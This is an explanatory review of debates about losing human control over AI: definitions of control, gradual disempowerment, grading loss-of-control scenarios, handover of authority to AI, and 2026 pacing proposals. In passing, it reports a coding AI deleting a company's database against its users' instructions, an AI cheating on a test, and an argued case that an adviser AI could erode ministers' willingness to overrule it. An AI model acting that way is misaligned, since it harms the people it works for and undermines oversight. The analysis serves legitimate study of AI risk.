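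The complaint is a little too sweeping, because some existing definitions of loss of control imply a clear idea of control over a machine. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects these definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An AI that cheats on a test arguably meets the European definition but not the international one. Chin and colleagues are more convincing when they separate control of a machine from control of the future, since these definitions cover only the machine.

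Lawyers and philosophers have a separate tradition of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that people have such control if they can understand how a system reaches its decisions, can intervene effectively, and remain answerable for the results. They add that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. The concept suits weapons, because somebody must take responsibility for a death, but it is less useful when a country can no longer feed itself, even if a minister is still responsible for food.

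### Four conditions for being in control

Yampolskiy's four kinds of control differ in how a machine responds to an order. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether the person giving the order gets what she wants. They define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, where the goals must be plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and a lottery winner did not control winning, because she could not do it reliably.

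The definition leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" to be judged in context, so it can cover both thermostats and parliaments. But two people could agree on all the facts about a government and still disagree about whether it is in control.

The definition separates an entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to achieve them. An entity can be a person, a company, a state or even an AI. To be in control, it must meet four conditions:

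1. It can set goals, and reset them when circumstances change.
2. Its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
3. Its system has the requisite variety that Ashby's law demands, meaning enough different responses.
4. The goals of any subsystems are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

Suppose an office's heating should keep it within two degrees of 20°C. A thermostat that takes one reading a day has a poor loop, because the room can freeze between readings. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety. If the cooling system has a different target and works against the heater, the subsystems are misaligned. If the owner turns the office into a cold store but cannot change the setting, she has lost control, even though the heating may work perfectly.

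Resetting goals matters because plans fail. A traveller stuck in traffic can save her holiday by booking a later flight, but if she insists on catching the original one, she may lose it. People can therefore give up a smaller goal and still control the larger one. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who moves a flock without directing every sheep. They do not think anyone can have absolute control, because no system has a response to everything that might happen.

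### Ashby's law in numbers

Suppose 12 different faults can strike a city's power grid, and an engineer who uses the same response to any two of them gets two different outcomes. If she has only three responses, she must use at least one of them for four or more faults, so at least four different outcomes remain possible whatever she chooses. To get the same outcome every time, she would need 12 responses.

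In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for only one fault, so the engineer can handle at most 3 of the 12 faults. If two outcomes are acceptable, she may be able to handle 6. People can therefore make control easier by making more outcomes tolerable, as a city does when it buys spare generators. They can also look for a response that works against many faults, such as a circuit breaker.

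Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety), and only effective variety counts. If the engineer's manual describes 12 responses but she has time to carry out only 3, her effective variety is 3.

She might gain variety by adding another AI as an assistant, with 4 responses of its own. If every pairing of her response with the assistant's has a different effect, they have 12 combined responses, which is enough. This assumes that the assistant can tell which fault has occurred, that it will choose the response she would want, and that she leaves it free to choose. If she allows it only 2 of its 4 responses because she doesn't trust the others, the pair have only 6, and at least two outcomes remain. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, because rules that keep a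 subsystem aligned usually reduce what it can do.

Other AIs can add variety, but the engineer then has to control the assistant as well as the grid. If the grid AI is a superintelligence working against her, it may also create faults that nobody has listed. If there were 120 faults, the pair's 12 responses would leave at least ten outcomes. The assistant might also share the grid AI's blind spots. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in 2025.

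People may also lose some of their own variety by relying on the assistant. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues describe, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Losing a skill is not always a loss of control. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but this would matter only if they could no longer buy matches.

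### A government with a superintelligent adviser

A government that relies on a superintelligent adviser could fail each of the four conditions even if the adviser obeys every instruction, never lies and doesn't want power, and ministers are allowed to ignore it or switch it off.

A government could lose the ability to set goals if its ministers began asking their AI adviser what to aim for. The adviser might favour aims it can measure, such as economic growth and shorter hospital waiting lists, until no minister had proposed anything else for years. Chin and colleagues warn that companies which adopt AI-written strategies may drift from their real values without making any decision that is clearly wrong. They suggest letting AI set minor goals that people can check, but limiting it to analysis for major ones. Ministers would find this division hard to maintain, because the AI's analysis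 would influence which options look reasonable. Goals could also become difficult to reset. If the adviser had designed a tax system that only it could operate, a new government might find the old policy too expensive to abandon.

The loop could fail even if every report were true. Ministers would learn about the country from the adviser's summaries, which might omit things the ministers did not know to ask about, and they might approve the adviser's proposals without reading them. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026 with an AI-generated slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

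The government's variety of responses would shrink if ministries dismissed the analysts whose work the adviser now did better. The cabinet could then only accept or reject each proposal. Rejection works against every kind of bad advice, but it leaves the government without a policy. The payments company Klarna had a mild version of this problem. It cut its workforce after an AI assistant took over two thirds of its customer service chats, then admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. A company can rehire within months, but a state that had trained no tax inspectors for twenty years would need much longer.

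Alignment could fail if each department had its own copy of the adviser, even if every copy obeyed its minister. The finance ministry's copy might cut hospital staff to meet a spending target while the health ministry's copy hired more to shorten waiting lists. A single adviser could settle the conflict, but it would be deciding how much money a life is worth unless the cabinet had already decided.

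None of this requires the adviser to want more influence, but it might have a reason to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent with the correct goal of serving human welfare could find it rational to leave people with formal authority but no real power. The paper treats human override as a setback for the agent, whatever its goal. An adviser that is sure it is right expects people to suffer each time ministers overrule it, so it has a reason to make ministers less inclined to overrule it. A corrigible adviser would not manipulate anyone, but one that always argues well could have much the same effect, and nobody has drawn a precise line between manipulation and good argument.

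### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It says that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and willing officials has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them, and even a dictator needs some cooperation. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for people.

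If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people, and people lose much of their ability to steer them deliberately. A strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Culture also loses a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose ground when their communities failed, but AIs could keep spreading it.

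People could lose control without anyone planning it. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People who then turn to the state to protect their place in the economy find that this influence has already changed the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They add that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

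Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share people control falls from 100 to 5 per cent. People are five times richer but decide very little of what the economy does, which is relative disempowerment. If competition from AI also makes land and energy twenty times more expensive, people can afford only a quarter as much of them as before. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs.

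Rising wages would not show that people were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. This is a useful warning, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both rising and falling wages would fit it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main force in history. In them, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, so events may take different paths or reverse. Merely expecting a singularity could cause upheaval before any machine does, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

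Jedlička gives a good reason to distrust any single forecast, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that people lose their means of resisting as machines replace their labour. If so, opposition is most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see. A violent conflict over AI could also leave people with less control than they had before.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might decide better and so increase their effective control. This can be true under Chin and colleagues' definition, because a government with better advice may achieve more of its goals, but it must still be able to choose new goals and take decisions back. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only when people lose,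 for good, every realistic means of restoring their influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether people could deal with these problems as they emerge, whereas it may be too late to respond once an AI takeover is apparent. A slow process gives people more time, and honest advisers could warn them, but people may not act on the warning. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades and have responded slowly, even though they kept the power to act.

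*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) disputes the view that economic growth or institutions will protect people. It argues that growth gives an AI that does not care about people no reason to share the proceeds, and that institutions work only while the AI would lose more, from a conflict and from going without people's work, than the share of resources people need. Suppose people need 10 per cent of all resources, and the AI would lose 7 per cent without their work and 5 per cent in a conflict. It does better to leave them their share, because taking that 10 per cent would lose it 12. Once it no longer needs their work, it would lose only 5 per cent by taking their share, so institutions no longer protect them. This argument does not apply to an AI that cares about people. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is more troubling because they think people could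 lose influence even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

The owners might then be the only people with any control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI aligned with human goals and powerful enough to dominate humanity might never itself disempower humanity, but would give whoever controlled it unparalleled power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power could become concentrated this way, but think much of it might pass to AI systems instead, leaving everyone worse off.

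### Grading a loss of control

While Chin and colleagues diagnose why control fails, Stix and colleagues at the research group Apollo Research grade how bad the failure is. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving a loss of control, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They graded these by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

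| Degree | What happens | Rough boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily | Costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure based on an American threshold for national emergencies |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost | Anything between the other two |
| Strict loss of control | Harm that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as extinction | An existential catastrophe |

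Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Even the least costly one costs about $30 billion, which is too much to count as a mere deviation. Deviations already happen, though, and Stix and colleagues mention a coding AI that deleted a company's entire database after its users had told it not to change anything.

The grades could help an emergency planner decide which failures deserve the most preparation, but the measurements behind them are weak. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the grades can't distinguish a severe harm that lasts a week from a mild one that can never be stopped. Gradual disempowerment could be mild for years and still be irreversible, but Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out because it is too uncertain. Economic cost would also be a poor measure of it, because in relative disempowerment the economy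 booms and the loss of control would look like a gain.

Their practical advice, which fits either approach, is to limit an AI to the settings, access and autonomy its task requires. They expect such limits to be necessary even if someone solves alignment, because a system with good aims can still malfunction. Chin and colleagues likewise think failures are inevitable, and they care most about whether failures spread. A delivery company, for example, can send another lorry if it loses one, but it can't deliver on time if it loses most of its drivers at once.

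### Control over a machine that resembles a person

According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged in 2022 the assumption behind most of this debate that control is good and losing it is bad. He argued that control can be direct or indirect, and robust or not, and that its value depends on who or what is controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over another person, as in slavery, is not. Some forms of control over an AI that resembled a person might therefore be wrong. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AIs is desirable.

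The two positions are compatible if the limits are right. An employer may direct her staff at work and dismiss them, but she does not own them. The comparison fits least well for the off switch, because a dismissed employee goes home, while a machine that is switched off may never run again. Pausing the machine and keeping a copy would be closer to dismissal. Nyholm's doubt also has force only if the machine has interests of its own, which a human face or voice would not show.

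The definition that Chin and colleagues propose avoids some of this difficulty, since people can be in control of their food supply without controlling every machine that helps to produce it. A delivery company, for example, controls its drivers indirectly by setting rules and offering bonuses, and the drivers mostly do what it needs. But such incentives work only on someone who needs what the company offers, and a superintelligence might need nothing from people. Indirect control over a person-like superintelligence might therefore be too weak, and direct control might be wrong. People could avoid that choice by not building such a machine, or they could accept the loss of control, as advocates of deliberately giving AI authority recommend.

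## Should people limit superintelligence or hand it authority? (2004–2026)

Handover means voluntarily giving AI systems lasting authority over society's decisions. A city that lets an AI run its power grid has delegated a job that it can take back. It would be a handover if the AI also decided who gets power first and what the city should give up to pay for it, and no later council could reverse the arrangement. The rival proposal is to limit how capable machines become, at least until people know how to stay in charge of them.

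### Trusting a machine to know what people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known plan for trusting a machine's judgement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He noted that an order is a poor guide to what a person wants. If a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the machine knows the diamond is in box B, giving him box B serves him better. Yudkowsky extended this from facts to values. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

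Yudkowsky wanted his plan to stop programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone forever, remove any reason to fight over who programs the machine, and keep humanity in charge of its own future. It is debatable whether the plan would keep humanity in charge, because decisions would rest with predicted versions of people, and actual people could not check the prediction. Yudkowsky did discuss letting one person look at the expected result and veto it, which would leave at least one decision to a living person.

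In 2018 the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold described the same difficulty as a trade-off between safety and autonomy. They argued that a superintelligence with ordinary human morals would be dangerous, since people treat strangers and animals badly, so people should want machines that are more ethical than humans. That creates a "getting started" problem, because people have to tell the machines what to aim for but disagree about it themselves. Yudkowsky's plan is an attempt to solve this problem.

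It also creates a "destination" problem, because machines with better morals than ours would probably stop us doing some things we now do, such as favouring our own group. Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. But they ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", even if nobody notices the fences. Their example is an AI that allocates a health service's resources. It might be fairer and more efficient than the present system, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

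### The best case on each side

Supporters of handover like to begin with cases where few people would mind deferring to a machine, such as self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports their argument that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and machines would cause only 200. Keeping human drivers would then mean 800 more deaths a year. If AI were as much better than people at preventing epidemics and wars, insisting on human judgement would do enormous harm, and supporters think it would be irrational or even unethical.

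Supporters of handing over authority can also argue that human control always means control by particular people. A superintelligence that obeys its owner would serve the owner's aims, good or bad, and the owner could be a dictator. A machine that served everyone impartially might rule better than whoever gained control of it first.

The writer Scott Alexander has defended something close to this. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as writing that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo, a science writer, thinks this is the version of handover Alexander prefers, but says she may have misread him. He is describing what to do after someone has solved alignment and verified the solution.

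Teslo herself objects that even in the happy version, people would be comfortably looked after in a civilisation they no longer direct. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI is benevolent.

I think the car example helps her more than it helps the other side. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. People can compare drivers by counting crashes because they agree that a good journey ends without one. No similar count could show that a machine would rule better, since people disagree about how much liberty to trade for safety and how much the living owe future generations. A machine might know far more than any voter about the consequences of each choice, which is a reason to ask its advice.

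The other weak point is that the handover would be permanent. Suppose people value the future at 1,000 years of the benefits a good AI ruler would bring, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that the machine they have built has a hidden flaw. If another year of checking would cut that chance to 0.8 per cent, they should wait, because on average they would gain two years' worth of benefits and lose one. They should stop waiting once another year of checking would gain them less than a year of benefits, so this argument supports delaying the handover but not refusing it for ever. Teslo's argument about consent would apply even to a machine that everyone knew to be flawless.

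### Calls for limits in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published, 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proved safe and controllable or never developed.

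The two conditions for lifting the ban are scientific consensus, which would address the danger, and public support, which would address consent. A machine that every expert trusted could still lack public support. Scientific consensus may also be harder to reach than it sounds. Researchers such as Yampolskiy think control is impossible in principle, and no test record could settle the matter. A ban that waited for agreement might therefore last a very long time, and some signatories would presumably be content with that.

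The people building the systems asked for something milder. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asked the American government to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories, including OpenAI staff. They wanted the world to be able to slow development, but left open when it should do so. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and Teslo has said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

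In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

### Who supports handover?

The word "handover" reached the newspapers that autumn, partly through Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball published a version of the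 lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's.

Ball distinguishes predicting handover from wanting it, but the two are easy to confuse. Elon Musk was making a prediction when he said that people will become "like pet Labradors", a remark Mills quotes. An unnamed employee of a large AI company was also making a prediction when he told Teslo that he could see no outcome other than handover once superintelligence arrived. Handover was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it was better than everyone dying. Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo thinks 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support handover. This is one writer's estimate, and it is hard to know how many of those people are merely resigned to handover.

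Other executives soon said they opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *New York Times* on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both think handing over control would be a "terrible idea" but differ about the risks and safeguards.

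On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that these executives were objecting to what she called "a common view inside Anthropic" that people should let superintelligent systems make some decisions for them. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees, which is a weaker claim than a common view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

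Mills also collected things Amodei had said himself:

- In February 2026 he said that people would really want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he expected AI systems to lead research projects and give orders to people.
- In an essay that year he suggested, as one possible future economy, that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps deriving this from human values.

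He had also said there would be many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei responded within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". That alone would not contradict Mills, who had reported a willingness to give up *some decision-making power*. But Amodei also wrote that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that giving AI the power to govern is a bad idea, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (凤凰网, 2026).

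He distinguished this from letting AI do particular jobs with less and less supervision, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. He thought the limit should be set at recursive self-improvement. He also accused his rivals of posturing, since they too sell models that automate ever more work.

The distinction between delegated work and political authority applies to most of what Mills quoted. Leading a research project is delegated work, while distributing a society's resources is an exercise of political authority. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. But he had offered an economy in which AI does this as a possibility, which doesn't mean he was campaigning for it.

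In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the denial matches everything Amodei has said in public. He calls Mills's framing uncharitable because anyone who uses a coding agent has already given an AI some decision-making power. Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

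In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects instead that building machines to replace people is itself undemocratic, because nobody voted for it or would if asked. On this view, it hardly matters whether Amodei wants AI to govern. If companies automate most of the work that gives people influence, they may bring about the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September. That is not a transfer of political power, but it makes Anthropic's staff more dependent on a system whose successors they are supposed to control.

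### Amodei's waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the September appeal into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit the models to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that individual states could exceed.

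His most distinctive proposal is a waiting period. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

Suppose a company would need 120 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, and a newly finished model would double the pace. If the company can use the new model immediately, it finishes in 60 days. If it must wait 60 days first, it does half the work at the old pace and the rest in 30 days, so it finishes in 90 days, a delay of only 30. But if the new model works ten times as fast, the company would finish in 12 days without the wait and 66 with it, a delay of 54. The waiting period therefore slows development little when progress is gradual, and most when a sudden jump might leave people no time to check what they have built.

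Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tried to estimate the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. If companies adopted the wait in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges. He welcomes the idea but wants longer waits.

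Anthropic has begun with less. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, and that it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid take-off, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement is longer but would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

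The deeper disagreement is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting them that low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if talks failed. If he is right that it would take many years, a delay of a few months would be useful mainly as practice.

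### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that maximising human empowerment is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed limits on how far AI exceeds people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also proposed that nobody should pass a capability threshold without showing that sufficient safeguards are in place.

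Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That could matter soon, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's pause in September significantly hurt its competitive position. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

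*People must remain in control of the future* does not give a number for the first limit, name anyone to check that companies obey, or propose a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the text, but it is too harsh on the idea. A limit that rises only when a company proves its safeguards would restrain the company if somebody else judged the proof, but if the company judges it, the limit is just a promise to be careful.

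The post leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. OpenAI has held this position since at least 2023 without saying how society would decide. That year, it wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

The principle also leaves open whether the human abilities that set the limit include help from AI assistants. If they don't, the limit will hardly ever rise. If they do, every better assistant justifies a more powerful superintelligence, and people's control comes to depend on the assistants being trustworthy.

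### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the best thing to track.

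A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of ½, ½, ¼ and 1. The losses are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 0. Their average is 0.69, and e^0.69 is about 2. The model's average uncertainty was therefore about the same as that of a choice between two equally likely options.

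OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2 per cent a year to about 14 per cent. A measure that can reveal such a change is useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for pacing but thinks it much better than counting computing power alone, since many recent gains come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

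Perplexity is harder to use for a legal limit. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the figure depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text it has to predict. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 10. If the first has a perplexity of 2, the second has a perplexity of 4, though neither predicts the passage better. A regulator could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Choosing the text is more difficult. Companies would all need the same test, and they could train on it once they had seen it, so someone independent would have to keep it secret.

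People also have no obvious place on the scale. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, so by this measure machines overtook us years ago. A limit on how far AI may exceed people would need some other comparison to be meaningful.

Perplexity does not measure controllability, and O'Shei is right that it can't show what an agent will do with access to real systems. In the experiment with the invented charter, a small change late in training determined whether a model followed its charter, and an earlier perplexity score could not have predicted the difference. Two models with identical scores might respond differently to an order to shut down. Better tools or longer reasoning can also make a model more capable without changing how well its network predicts text.

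OpenAI proposes using perplexity to decide when a company must prove that its safeguards work, but the proof itself would have to come from elsewhere. Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several such measures, which seems about right. A regulator could use it to identify new models that deserve a closer look. Someone would still have to define "sufficient" safeguards, and the methods for testing them do not yet extend to a superintelligence.

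### Is there anything between handover and not building?

Mowshowitz thinks the companies are avoiding the main question. He writes that most of their leaders know people don't want to hand authority over to AI, but that every alternative he has seen is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that would be better than handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

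Competition is the most plausible source of the instability. If superintelligent advisers are widely available, a company or country that checks every decision will lose to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, as saying that opposing handover is easy in principle, but organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. A rule that models must accept shutdown, such as Microsoft's, doesn't help if nobody is willing to shut them down for fear of losing to competitors.

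The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes a plan of the kind Mowshowitz doubts. He would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep the well-behaved ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but points out that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Both think people will lose control quickly on the present path.

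Mowshowitz doesn't know of a stable arrangement, but he has not shown that none exists. The proposals of November 2026 do not refute him. If governments strictly enforced OpenAI's limits, companies would not build a superintelligence until someone had proved that the safeguards worked, which for now is the same as the plan he prefers. If governments let the limits rise whenever a competitor came close, people would end up relying on machines they could not oversee. Amodei's waiting periods would leave more time to find a better arrangement but do not provide one.

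Some experts think this dispute is premature. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text are far from general intelligence, because they lack lasting memory, a grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan well. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken his argument about abstract reasoning, but they provide little evidence about how well such systems understand the physical world. If LeCun is right, limits on superintelligence would do almost no harm for now, because no company is close to reaching them. But perplexity would be a poor basis for those limits, because a limit on text prediction might hold back systems that were never going to be dangerous and miss a dangerous one built on a different design.
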